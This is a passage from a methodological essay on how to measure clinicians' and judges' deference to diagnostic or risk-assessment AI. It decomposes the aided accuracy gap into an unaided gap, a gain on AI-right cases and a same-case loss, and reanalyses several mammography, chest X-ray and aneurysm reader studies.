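An index of 1 means that readers are right exactly when the AI is. In the original illustration, readers miss 18% of the easy cancers that the software missed and 14% of those it marked, so t is 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.04. For difficult cancers, the miss rates are 90% and 40%, so t is 0.50.

The aided gap is the same index calculated for the whole test set, treated as a single class. In the illustration it is 43 points, close to the index for the difficult class, although 80% of the cancers are in the easy class, where t is only 0.04. If t were zero in both classes, and readers missed 14% of easy cancers and 40% of difficult ones whatever the software did, the gap would still be 12 points.

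Strigini and colleagues warn against reading t(x) as the software's influence on readers, for two reasons. The first is that the index compares readers' performance when the output is wrong with their performance when it is right, and readers given wrong output may not perform as they would with none. Readers who had learned to distrust and disregard the software would have an index of zero in every class, but they might still do worse than readers without it, because the marks could distract them.

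The second reason is that a class may mix easier and harder cases. A high t(x) could mean that the cases are alike and readers depend on the software to find the cancer, perhaps because they defer more when a case is hard. It could also mean that the AI and the readers both tend to succeed on the easier cases in the class and fail on the harder ones.

Mixing cancers of different difficulty can produce the illustration's index of 0.50 even if readers ignore the software. Suppose that they do, and that the 200 difficult cancers consist of two groups of 100. In the milder group, the software finds every cancer and readers miss 31%. In the harder group, the software misses 82% and readers miss 90%. All 82 of the software's misses are in the harder group, so readers miss 90% of them. The software finds 118 cancers, 100 milder and 18 harder, and readers miss about 47 of these, or 40%. Both rates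 match those in the illustration.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about better software. Strigini and colleagues calculated that a tenfold cut in the software's error rate on difficult cancers would reduce the share that readers miss from 60.5% to 42.1%. This assumes that readers would detect the newly marked cancers as often as they detect those already marked. If readers ignore the software, as in the mixture, they will still miss 60.5%.

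A researcher who suspects that a class mixes easier and harder cases can divide it further, but each part may also be mixed. Strigini and colleagues thought it better to call t(x) a "coherence index" than an "importance index", since it measures how closely readers' errors follow the software's but doesn't show why. Telling the explanations apart would require a more detailed analysis, and they thought the necessary trials might not be feasible.

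## Defining deference as a change on the same case

The aided gap and the index t(x) both compare readers' accuracy on one set of cases with their accuracy on another. Deference is a change in what a reader decides about a single case. To measure it, a researcher has to compare the reader's decision with the one they would have made on the same case under different conditions.

### Three possible results

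A reader could decide the same case with no AI, with correct advice or with incorrect advice. Y(none), Y(right) and Y(wrong) denote the results, each equal to 1 if the decision is correct and 0 if it is not. For example, a radiologist might report a small collapsed lung on an X-ray when she reads it alone or when a program flags it, but not when the program marks the X-ray as clear. For this radiologist and this X-ray, Y(none) = 1, Y(right) = 1 and Y(wrong) = 0.

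Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The claim "the AI misled her" is therefore incomplete unless we say what she would have seen instead of the wrong output. The alternative could be no output or the correct output, and the size of the effect depends on which one we choose.

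McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, apply this idea to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to hire an applicant. They list what a person would decide after a recommendation to hire, a recommendation not to hire and no recommendation, which gives eight possible patterns. They then assume that advice can only move people towards what it recommends, which leaves four. For a diagnosis with two possible answers, the four patterns are:

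| Reader's pattern on this case | Incorrect advice | No AI | Correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right whatever the advice | Right | Right | Right |
| Right alone, follows advice | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Wrong alone, follows advice | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong whatever the advice | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

In one of the excluded patterns, a reader would be wrong alone but right after incorrect advice, perhaps because an odd suggestion made her look again. McLaughlin and Spiess consider such responses counter-intuitive, but a reader study cannot rule them out.

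Nobody can observe all three results at once. After the radiologist has read the X-ray with the wrong output, we know only Y(wrong). Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference and describes two ways around it.

One approach is to observe the same thing twice, as people do when they flick a light switch on and off to see what it controls. This works if the response doesn't depend on when it is measured and the first measurement doesn't affect the second. A cross-over reader study relies on both assumptions. The weeks between sessions help keep the first reading from affecting the second, but they don't make a reader's responses stable over time, since a radiologist who calls a borderline X-ray abnormal in March may call it normal in May without any AI.

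The other way is to estimate the average change across cases, without identifying which individual decisions changed. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this in a Wisconsin court, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must post cash bail. A risk-assessment tool produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen subset, which made the two groups of cases comparable on average. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases in which the judge saw it and 69.9% of the cases in which the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, which suggests much less reliance than the 75.5% figure would on its own.

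### Three comparisons

The difference Y(none) − Y(wrong) is the harm from wrong advice relative to working alone. The same-case loss is the average of this difference over the cases where the AI is wrong. Of the four patterns in the table, only the reader who is right when working alone and follows advice contributes to this loss.

Comparing wrong advice with right advice gives Y(right) − Y(wrong), the total influence of the advice. This also includes the reader who is wrong alone and follows advice, whose answer depends on the AI although wrong advice costs her nothing. Total influence is the sum of the harm that wrong advice does and the help that right advice gives:

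Y(right) − Y(wrong) = [Y(none) − Y(wrong)] + [Y(right) − Y(none)]

The two comparisons can give very different figures. Suppose 100 readers assess the same X-ray. Of these, 30 are right whatever the advice, 20 are right alone but follow advice, 40 are wrong alone but follow advice, and 10 are wrong whatever the advice. Without AI, 50 are right. Correct advice raises the number to 90, and incorrect advice lowers it to 30. The harm from incorrect advice is 20 points (50 minus 30), while the total influence of advice is 60 points (90 minus 30). Reporting total influence as harm would overstate the harm threefold.

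With natural errors, researchers can observe only the harm, because the program has no correct output to show for an image it got wrong. To measure total influence, experimenters must assign the advice themselves. Assigned errors can also be used to measure harm. In the pilot study reported in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), for example, radiologists read the same chest X-rays first without AI and then with sham results.

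The third comparison, between AI-wrong and AI-right cases, involves different cases. Holland distinguishes causes, which could have been different for the same unit, from attributes, which could not. Whether a reader sees a program's output is a cause, because the researcher could have hidden it. A particular program's failure on a particular image is closer to an attribute of the image. Comparing images that differ in this attribute shows an association, which may or may not reflect the program's effect on readers.

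Researchers still use this comparison to judge how well people tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on ways of displaying AI advice, plots the share of correct advice that participants followed against the share of incorrect advice that they overrode. With one display, they followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice. With another, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. The paper concludes that the displays changed how often people followed the AI without making them better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

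However, these figures can include agreement that the AI did not cause, as can the share of misses that readers "followed" in the fetal ultrasound study. If the task had only two possible answers, participants could have ignored the first display and still produced its figures by being 67.8% accurate on the cases the AI got right and 43.8% accurate on the cases it got wrong. The difference between the two displays is better evidence of influence, provided that comparable people saw the same cases with each.

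### The aided gap in three parts

The aided gap mixes the comparison between different cases with two comparisons on the same cases. Let a_R and a_W be aided readers' accuracy on AI-right and AI-wrong cases, and let u_R and u_W be the corresponding unaided accuracies. The aided gap is a_R − a_W. Adding and subtracting u_R and u_W gives:

a_R − a_W = (u_R − u_W) + (a_R − u_R) + (u_W − a_W)

In words:

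aided gap = unaided gap + gain on AI-right cases + same-case loss on AI-wrong cases

This is arithmetic and holds for any four percentages. Treating the gain and the loss as effects of the AI also requires assuming that the aided and unaided readings are comparable, either because the same people did both or because the researchers randomised who saw the AI. Holland derives a similar equation for a treatment that has the same effect on everyone, in which the observed difference between two groups is that effect plus the difference that would have existed without the treatment. The equation for diagnostic AI needs two effect terms because the AI can help on some cases and harm on others.

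A wide gap does not show whether the AI is useful overall. If the AI is wrong on a share q of the cases, its effect on readers' overall accuracy is:

change in accuracy = (1 − q) × gain − q × loss

A larger gain widens the gap and raises overall accuracy, whereas a larger loss widens the gap and lowers overall accuracy.

### A chest X-ray survey

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) gives all four percentages. The researchers recruited 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, for an online survey that used 24 chest X-rays from a public collection. The AI was a neural network that came with the collection. The researchers chose images so that its diagnosis was right on two thirds of them, so its errors were natural but more common than in a random sample of images.

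Each physician diagnosed 12 of the images, choosing from 14 answers. Three images came with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with the diagnosis and an optional heat map of the image regions it was based on, three with the diagnosis and four example images of the same disease, and three with no AI. The survey assigned these conditions to the images at random, so the physicians who had no AI for an image were comparable with those who did.

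With the AI's diagnosis alone, physicians were right on 64% of the AI-right cases and 27% of the AI-wrong cases. With no AI, they were right on 45% and 24% of the same two groups. In percentage points:

37 = 21 + 19 − 3

More than half of the aided gap was present without AI. Correct advice, which raised accuracy by 19 points, accounts for the rest. The last term, the measured loss on the AI-wrong cases, is negative because physicians did slightly better with wrong advice than with none.

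Solomon and colleagues infer from the strong relation between the AI's correctness and the physicians' accuracy that physicians are "overly trusting of AI predictions". They also point out that the same gap in accuracy appears without AI, and suggest that the cases the AI got wrong may simply be harder. Elsewhere, they write that clinicians fall back on their own expertise when the AI is wrong.

The four percentages best fit the explanation that these cases were difficult. Excessive trust should have made physicians less accurate on the AI-wrong cases than they were alone, but their accuracy did not measurably fall. The figures do not show that physicians recognised the AI's mistakes and relied on their own judgement, because accuracy would also have stayed about the same if most of them could not diagnose these X-rays with or without the AI.

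All of these estimates are imprecise. On the AI-wrong cases, the 95% confidence interval is 13–42% with the AI's diagnosis and 10–39% without it. Each physician read only three images without AI, and on average one of them was an AI-wrong case, so the unaided figure comes from about 69 readings of eight images. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 17 points to an improvement of about 23. The 12-point loss that Jabbour and colleagues found among clinicians treating respiratory failure is within that range.

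The study also found no significant difference in how much the AI's correctness mattered across the four conditions, including the one with no AI. It therefore can't establish that the AI widened the gap, although the estimated gap rose from 21 to 37 points.

Physicians working alone were right on only 24% of the cases the AI got wrong, so their accuracy could have fallen by at most 24 points even if they had all copied the AI. A small loss on cases this hard is therefore weak evidence of how the same physicians would respond to wrong advice on an X-ray they could read.

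Patient Care's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* reports an experiment with an older type of software, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Among cancers that appeared within a year, radiologists' sensitivity for those the software had marked was 82.7% without the software and 83.1% with it. For those it had not marked, sensitivity fell from 37.4% without the software to 30.1% with it. The table applies the identity to these cancers, to the three forms of AI advice in the X-ray survey and to the respiratory failure study, with all figures in percentage points.

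| Study | Aided gap | Unaided gap | Gain on AI-right cases | Same-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Care, cancers on mammograms | 53.0 | 45.3 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Solomon and colleagues, diagnosis with example images | 42 | 21 | 24 | −3 |
| Solomon and colleagues, diagnosis with heat map | 40 | 21 | 20 | −1 |
| Solomon and colleagues, diagnosis alone | 37 | 21 | 19 | −3 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, respiratory failure | 31 | 14 | 5 | 12 |

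The study with the smallest aided gap has the largest loss. The mammography experiment has the largest gap, 53 points, but about 45 of those points existed without the software. Its loss of 7.3 points is still not trivial. Radiologists working alone found 37.4% of the unmarked cancers, so the loss amounts to about a fifth of the cancers they would otherwise have found.

### What the same-case loss counts

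The same-case loss is a net figure, the readers who did worse with wrong advice minus those who did better, so it can be zero even if the AI changed many answers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) warn in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* that common assessment methods can miss decisions that a computer aid makes worse.

Some researchers count only the harmful changes. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference standard, because one form of DNA test needs at least that share. In 7% of the AI-aided judgements, about 39 of 560, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after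 seeing its wrong estimate. The researchers call this percentage the automation bias rate.

That rate would probably not be zero even if the AI had no influence. A pathologist who estimates 27% one week and 23% two weeks later has crossed the threshold without the AI's influence, but if the AI was wrong on that image, the change would count as automation bias. The same-case loss offsets such changes against similar ones in the other direction. However, the 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among AI-wrong cases must be higher.

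Deference is harder to identify when the AI affects a reader without persuading her that its answer is right. For example, a radiologist may search a mammogram less thoroughly because the AI has not marked it, and miss a cancer she would have found alone. This miss counts towards the same-case loss, and it is also deference as defined here, because an unmarked image is an AI output and she has moved towards it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, describe omission errors of this kind as "apparent over-reliance".

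The right comparison for this radiologist is a reading without software. McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish the decision a person makes when an algorithm gives no recommendation from the decision the same person would make without the algorithm. A radiologist who knows that the software usually marks cancers can take an unmarked image as some evidence that no cancer is present. If researchers used unmarked images as their "no AI" condition, they would include this effect in the baseline and fail to measure it.

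The same-case loss measures how much the AI's presence changed accuracy, but not how the software caused the miss. Radiologists could lose 7.3 points because they took a missing mark as an all-clear, because they ended the search early or because marks elsewhere on the image drew their attention. Eye-tracking can help separate these explanations. Trust is one possible motive, but *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that people may also accept wrong output by mistake or to avoid responsibility for a decision.

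A second difficult example is a reader who, when working with AI, demands more evidence before calling any scan abnormal. Suppose she finds 80% of cancers alone and 75% with the software running, whether or not it flags them. On the cancers the software missed, the same-case loss is 5 points. But she has not deferred on any of them, since she would have missed just as many if the software had flagged them.

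Such shifts are plausible. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* suggests that when AI sorts examinations by likelihood of cancer, a radiologist whose list has a higher share of cancers may unconsciously change how readily she calls a scan abnormal. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a person's response to a recommendation can also depend on the whole algorithm and on past experience with it.

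A researcher can check for a general shift by looking at the cancers the software found. The stricter reader's accuracy falls by 5 points on these too, so the gain is −5, the loss is 5, and the aided gap equals the unaided gap. In the mammography experiment, sensitivity on the marked cancers rose by 0.4 points, which is evidence against a general shift, though the marks may have offset one. Comparing wrong advice with right advice on the same case removes such a shift, because the AI is present in both conditions.

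Misses and false alarms also need separate calculations. A stricter reader raises fewer false alarms, so she improves on the normal scans that the software wrongly flagged. Pooling these scans with the cancers the software missed could give a loss of zero, because her gains on the normal scans could offset her losses on the cancers.

The third example is a reader who would have been wrong alone and becomes more confident when the AI gives the same wrong answer. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) cites Rosenbacke's term for this, "false confirmation". This does not add to the same-case loss, because the answer is wrong with or without the AI. The AI may still have done harm, because the added confidence might keep a doctor from ordering another test.

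Researchers disagree about whether it counts as reliance when a reader's own answer already matches the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance only for cases where the two answers differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also holds that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI already agree. But Raees and Papangelis describe a third approach, the "dominance" view, which includes these cases and labels them "detrimental reliance". Like the traditional view's "over-reliance", that label is open to the objection that the AI may have changed nothing.

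Right-or-wrong scores are not enough to measure this kind of influence. Solomon and colleagues asked physicians to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and found only marginal differences between conditions, so their survey offers little sign of false confirmation. However, it could have missed cases of deference. With 14 possible answers, a physician who would have chosen one wrong diagnosis working alone might have switched to the AI's different wrong diagnosis. That switch could change the patient's treatment without changing the physician's accuracy.

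Graded answers can also show when AI influences a reader without changing the diagnosis. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, on the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating, "unremarkable", in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Some of the inexperienced readers may have moved only one step up the scale and still decided against an aneurysm, a change that a right-or-wrong score would not have recorded.

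## Unaided control arms

To calculate the same-case loss, researchers have to estimate how accurately readers would have judged the AI-wrong cases without the AI. They can show the cases to different readers, show them to the same readers in a separate session, or ask each reader for a decision just before the AI's output appears. Each method relies on a different assumption.

### Where the unaided readings come from

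When one group of readers uses the AI and another works unaided, researchers assume that the two groups would have scored the same had neither seen the AI's output. Random allocation makes this true on average, but readers differ so much that small groups can be unequal by chance. Among 19 British mammogram readers who worked without software in a 2004 experiment, the share of cancers found ranged from 50% to 87%. Separate groups do prevent memory from affecting the results, because no reader sees a case twice.

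Using the same readers with and without AI removes the differences between people, but researchers then have to assume that only the availability of AI changed between sessions. Readers may also remember some cases, tire of the task or get used to a test set with an unusual number of cancers.

The FDA guidance describes a schedule that deals with some of these problems. Researchers randomly split the cases into groups A and B. Readers use the AI for group B only in the first session and for group A only in the second. If readers become stricter in the second session, their aided readings of group A and unaided readings of group B are affected about equally, so the change cancels out when researchers compare aided with unaided accuracy. It doesn't cancel out if every reader does all the unaided readings first. The schedule also doesn't protect against carry-over, such as when a reader learns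 from the AI's marks in the first session and then reads better alone in the second.

In the sequential design, the reader answers alone and then sees the AI's output. This design relies on her first answer being the one she would have given if no AI output were coming. The FDA is concerned that readers may "undercall" at this stage, reporting too little because they know they will get another look. Undercalling makes the AI seem more helpful than it is. It also hides harm on cancers the AI missed, because it lowers the unaided accuracy from which any loss is measured. As a remedy, the FDA suggests withholding the AI's output for a random fraction of cases and telling the reader only after she has answered.

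The choice of control can change the result. Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues (2010), in *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection*, analysed an experiment in which the same 19 observers did both kinds of unaided reading. They looked for polyps on CT scans of the colon from 100 patients. They detected 46.5% of the colon segments that contained polyps when they read without the software in a separate session, 48.7% when they answered just before the software's marks appeared, and 51.7% with the marks. The software's benefit was therefore 5.2 percentage points against the first control and 3.0 against the second.

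Before seeing the marks, these observers found slightly more polyps and raised slightly more false alarms than in the separate session, so they did not undercall. They seem to have become a little readier to report something. Obuchowski and colleagues consider the differences small and conclude that both designs give similar estimates of the software's effect. They also found that the sequential design was more precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.6 points for the benefit, compared with 1.2 to 9.3 points for separate sessions. But a shift of two points could matter to someone measuring a loss of five or six.

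The sequential design can also miss a type of deference in which readers stop searching early because the AI marked nothing. A reader who has already searched the image and committed to an answer cannot do this. If hospitals will have the output on screen from the start, a sequential study will probably underestimate how many cancers readers miss by stopping early. The design is better suited to studying software that hospitals use as a second check. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* lists an initial unaided reading, with the reader's impression documented, among possible safeguards for clinical work. A hospital that adopted this safeguard would also collect an unaided reading of every case.

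### A control group recruited afterwards

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment that began without a control arm. It followed up a British trial of R2 ImageChecker, a program that marks areas of a mammogram that may contain cancer. In that trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without the marks, and the marks made no significant difference to average sensitivity or specificity. Alberdi and colleagues wanted to estimate how often readers fail when the program fails, a quantity in the model by Strigini and colleagues. But the program had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few for this estimate.

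They therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases from the manufacturer's collection, half of them cancers. The program had correctly marked 10 of the cancers, marked only the wrong places on another 11, and marked nothing on the remaining 9. These errors were all natural, but the researchers had deliberately chosen a set with many of them. To keep readers from noticing, they matched the trial's sets as closely as they could in size, number of correctly marked cancers, and how often the program marked normal cases.

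Twenty readers from the trial judged the new set once, with the program's marks. They recalled (asked back for further tests) only 52% of the women with cancer, whereas readers using the program in the trial had recalled 76%. Alberdi and colleagues thought the program's errors might have misled the readers, or the cancers might have been unusually hard to see. To find out, they recruited 19 other readers to judge the same 60 cases without the marks.

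With the marks, readers made the correct decision on 81% of the correctly marked cancers, 53% of the wrongly marked ones and 21% of the unmarked ones. Without the marks, readers were right on 90%, 66% and 46% of the same three groups. Splitting the aided gap between correctly marked and unmarked cancers into an unaided gap, a gain and a loss, as in the previous section, gives the following in percentage points:

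60 = 44 − 9 + 25

Most of the gap, 44 of the 60 points, was present among readers without the program. The unmarked cancers were much harder for people as well as for the software. But difficulty can't explain why readers with the program recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Recall was 25 points lower with the program for the unmarked cancers, 13 points lower for the wrongly marked ones, and about 18 points lower for all 20 cancers that the program missed.

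The middle term is negative because readers with the program also did 9 points worse than readers without it on the cancers it had marked correctly. Deferring to those marks would have made them more accurate, so something else must have lowered their recall rate, unless the difference was due to chance. That is possible because the difference was not statistically significant.

The results also depend on a few cases. Sixteen of the 20 readers with marks recalled the same unmarked cancer, and those 16 recalls make up more than two fifths of the group's correct decisions on all nine unmarked cancers. Seven of the other eight each had at most two recalls from this group. Two of those seven had none, although six of the 19 readers without marks recalled one of them and four recalled the other.

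### Were the readers with marks simply stricter?

A reader who is stricter in general also raises fewer false alarms, so the normal cases can help show whether the first group was stricter. The table gives the share of readings that ended in recall, which is the right decision for cancers and the wrong one for normal cases.

| Cases | Recalled without marks | Recalled with marks | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
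|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers, correctly marked (10) | 90% | 81% | 9 | 0.75 |
| Cancers, wrongly marked (11) | 66% | 53% | 13 | 0.54 |
| Cancers, unmarked (9) | 46% | 21% | 25 | 1.16 |
| Normal, marked (12) | 13% | 8% | 5 | 0.54 |
| Normal, unmarked (18) | 12% | 6% | 6 | 0.76 |

Readers with the program recalled fewer cases in all five groups, whatever the program had marked. A group of readers who were generally stricter about recalling cases would produce the same pattern.

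The last column gives the falls in log-odds, which are easier to compare. The log-odds of recall are the natural logarithm of the ratio of readings that ended in recall to readings that did not. Percentage points are misleading here because the groups start from such different levels. A fall of only nine points, from 90% to 81%, nearly doubles the number of missed cancers. When readers become stricter, recall usually drops by the most points on cases that about half of them would have recalled, and by fewer on cases that almost all or almost none would have recalled. The fall in log-odds varies less between these cases.

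Recall fell by 25 percentage points for the unmarked cancers and by 9 for the correctly marked ones. When the falls are compared on the log-odds scale, only about 8 points of that 16-point difference are attributable to the missing marks. The log-odds of recall fell by 1.16 for the unmarked cancers and by 0.75 for the correctly marked ones. A fall of 0.75 would have lowered recall of the unmarked cancers from 46% to 29%, instead of the observed 21%. The log-odds fell by less for the wrongly marked cancers than for the correctly marked ones.

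Neither scale is certain to be right, and with only ten correctly marked cancers, the amount to subtract is also uncertain. But the comparison shows how much the estimate of deference depends on the other differences between the two groups of readers.

The groups differed in several such ways because Alberdi and colleagues could not randomise. They planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. They describe the two groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with the program were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. Readers with the program noted suspicious areas on printed copies of the mammograms, while the others used blank diagrams of the breast. The FDA recommends that both arms use the same reading method, so that the device is the only thing that differs.

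The trial data could show whether the first group had been stricter from the start. All 20 of the first group's members and 11 of the 19 in the second had taken part in the trial, in which everyone read both with and without marks. If the 20 had also recalled fewer cases than the 11 in the unaided readings, the new experiment would have overstated the program's effect. Alberdi and colleagues do not report this comparison.

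The program could also have made readers stricter. In each set of cases in the trial, it had left only one or two cancers and 6 to 11 normal cases unmarked, so readers had reason to take an unmarked mammogram as a sign that nothing was wrong. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers searched unmarked mammograms less thoroughly, or noticed something doubtful but dismissed it because there was no mark. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four wrongly thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found its marks more useful than before.

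These explanations fit the large fall in recalls of unmarked cancers and the smaller fall in recalls of unmarked normal cases. They don't explain why readers also recalled fewer of the cancers that the program had marked in the right place.

### What the judges' ratings add

Alberdi and colleagues also tried to measure the difficulty of each cancer directly. They asked six of the most senior or experienced readers from the unaided group to look at the 30 cancers again, this time with information about each cancer's location and type. The six then estimated what proportion of readers would recall each case.

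The six judges' average estimates had a correlation of 0.843 with how many of the 19 unaided readers had recalled each cancer. This figure is somewhat inflated because the judges were among those readers and could look up their own earlier decisions. It still suggests that experienced readers can rank cancers by difficulty fairly well when they know the answer.

For seven of the cancers, at least three judges thought that few or no readers would recall the woman. Alberdi and colleagues decided that six of the seven were probably invisible on a mammogram and repeated the analysis without them. This left five unmarked cancers, on which readers made the right decision 33% of the time when they had the program's marks and 54% when they did not. This 21-point difference was still highly significant, and they concluded that both difficulty and the program's errors had contributed to the poor results.

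The result is less clear on the log-odds scale. The fall from 54% to 33% is 0.87, only slightly more than the fall of 0.75 for the correctly marked cancers, none of which the researchers had excluded. If the readers with marks were stricter by 0.75 on every case, recall of the five cancers would have fallen to about 36% anyway, and the missing marks would account for only about 3 of the 21 percentage points. If the two groups of readers were equivalent, the program would account for all 21.

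It is also doubtful that the six excluded cancers were invisible. The published percentages imply that readers without marks recalled them about 45% of the time, but recalled only 12–13% of the normal cases. Readers with marks recalled the excluded cancers about 18% of the time. Readers may have recalled some of these women because of something other than the cancer, and the study would have counted those decisions as correct. But the mammograms evidently looked suspicious to many readers. The researchers excluded the cancers on which the two groups differed most.

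### Unaided first, then AI

Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action* (*Radiology*, July 2026), avoided differences between groups by using the same readers twice. Ten readers from the British national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they judged the same mammograms with Lunit's commercial program, which scores areas of the image from 0 to 100 for suspicion of cancer and displays those that score 10 or more. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes in both rounds.

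The researchers had enriched the set with the program's errors. The set contained 14 cancers that the program had missed, 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, 26 cancers that it had correctly marked, and 6 normal mammograms that it had left unmarked.

On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (10 cancers) without AI to 39% (5 or 6 cancers) with it. On the normal mammograms that the program wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

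With AI, readers therefore scored 39% both on the program's misses and on its false alarms. Compared with their unaided readings, this was a fall of 32 points on the misses and a rise of 18 on the false alarms. The wrongly marked mammograms were normal images that looked abnormal to readers even before they saw the marks. Someone who saw only the aided results might wrongly conclude that the false alarms had misled readers as badly as the misses.

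However, in both changes, readers recalled fewer women in the second round. Recall fell from 71% to 39% on the missed cancers and from 79% to 61% on the wrongly marked normal mammograms. These falls are about 1.34 and 0.88 in log-odds, so if readers had become stricter on all mammograms by the smaller amount, that would account for most of the fall on the missed cancers.

Because every reader worked without AI first, the study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the reading order. Readers who suspect that a test set is full of cancers may call back too many women at first and become more selective as they get used to the set. The readers in this study might also have remembered some of the mammograms after six weeks, though it isn't obvious why memory alone would make them call back fewer women.

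Deference to the program could also have reduced false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of the normal mammograms, on which the program displayed three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they read alone, but only two did so with the program. The researchers counted the program as wrong because it displayed any areas at all. But a reader who was already worried about one of them might have found a score of 35 reassuring, moved towards the program's assessment and so reached the right answer.

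Sensitivity on the 26 correctly marked cancers would help show whether readers had become stricter in general, but the abstract by Taib and colleagues reports accuracy only for the cases the program got wrong.

The eye-tracking results give some further evidence. According to the abstract, readers made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) on the cancers that the program missed, 0.44 per second with AI versus 0.47 without. Their fixations were slightly shorter on the normal mammograms that it wrongly marked, 0.54 seconds with AI versus 0.56 without. AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers instead, but *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) matches the abstract.

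Hall also quotes the researchers as saying that readers' fixations changed only when the AI was wrong. This counts against a general order effect, since readers who were bored or familiar with the images should have searched all of them differently. But the changes are only about 4–6%, and a change that is statistically significant in one group of cases but not in another may still be similar in size in both. Readers can also become stricter without moving their eyes differently, because they apply the threshold for recall after they have looked at a suspicious area.

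The researchers infer that makers of such software should prioritise reducing misses, since readers may dismiss false alarms. Hall goes further and presents false alarms as comparatively low-risk, arguing that readers maintained good specificity. But with a specificity of 39%, readers still recalled most of the women whose normal mammograms the program had marked. Readers had no marks to dismiss in the first round, so the improvement doesn't show that they recognised the marks as wrong.

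AuntMinnie's report also compares different cases. Readers took a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none, and the article says that more marks "led to" longer reading times. Mammograms with many marks probably contain more to examine, so readers might have needed some of those nine extra seconds even without the program.

### A cross-over study with false alarms

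*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, whose suspicion ratings appeared in the previous section, used a schedule close to the one the FDA describes. The study randomly divided 20 brain scans into two sets. In each session, the nine readers had the AI for one set but not the other, and they swapped the sets after an average of 45 days. A general change in the readers' strictness between sessions would therefore have largely cancelled out. The balance was not quite exact, because one set contained four of the ten scans with false alarms and the other six.

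The false alarms were natural errors made by a commercial program in routine use at an outpatient practice in Munich. The researchers found them by searching the text of the practice's radiology reports. In each case the program had mistaken a normal feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel or a slight widening where a branch begins, for an aneurysm. The search could only find errors that left some trace in a report, so it probably favoured false alarms that a radiologist had already recognised. It could easily have missed more convincing ones that the reporting radiologist accepted as aneurysms.

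The study's setup also encouraged readers to rely on the program. Before the first session, the researchers showed readers five examples in which the program had correctly found an aneurysm, partly to build trust. They then told readers to look at the program's findings before examining the original images. Readers did not know that half of the test scans contained a false alarm.

Only the three inexperienced readers changed their ratings significantly. Over 30 readings of the falsely marked vessels, they also recommended a follow-up MRI scan more often, 9 times without AI and 21 times with it. Recommendations rose from 7 to 9 among the moderately experienced readers and fell from 8 to 6 among the very experienced readers, but neither change was significant.

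The swapped schedule cannot rule out that the AI itself changed readers' threshold for suspecting an aneurysm. Every scan in the study had at least one marked vessel, either a real aneurysm or a false alarm. If working with the program made inexperienced readers more likely to suspect an aneurysm anywhere in the brain, they would have become more suspicious of the false alarms and also found more real aneurysms. Both happened, with sensitivity rising from 69% to 100%, but both would also be expected if the readers had deferred to the marks.

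Readers rated each artery at the front of the brain separately, so comparing arteries within the same scans could help distinguish these explanations. A general change would have made readers more suspicious of arteries the program had not marked too, while deference to the marks would have made them more suspicious mainly of the marked ones. The paper's analysis of bias covers only the falsely marked locations.

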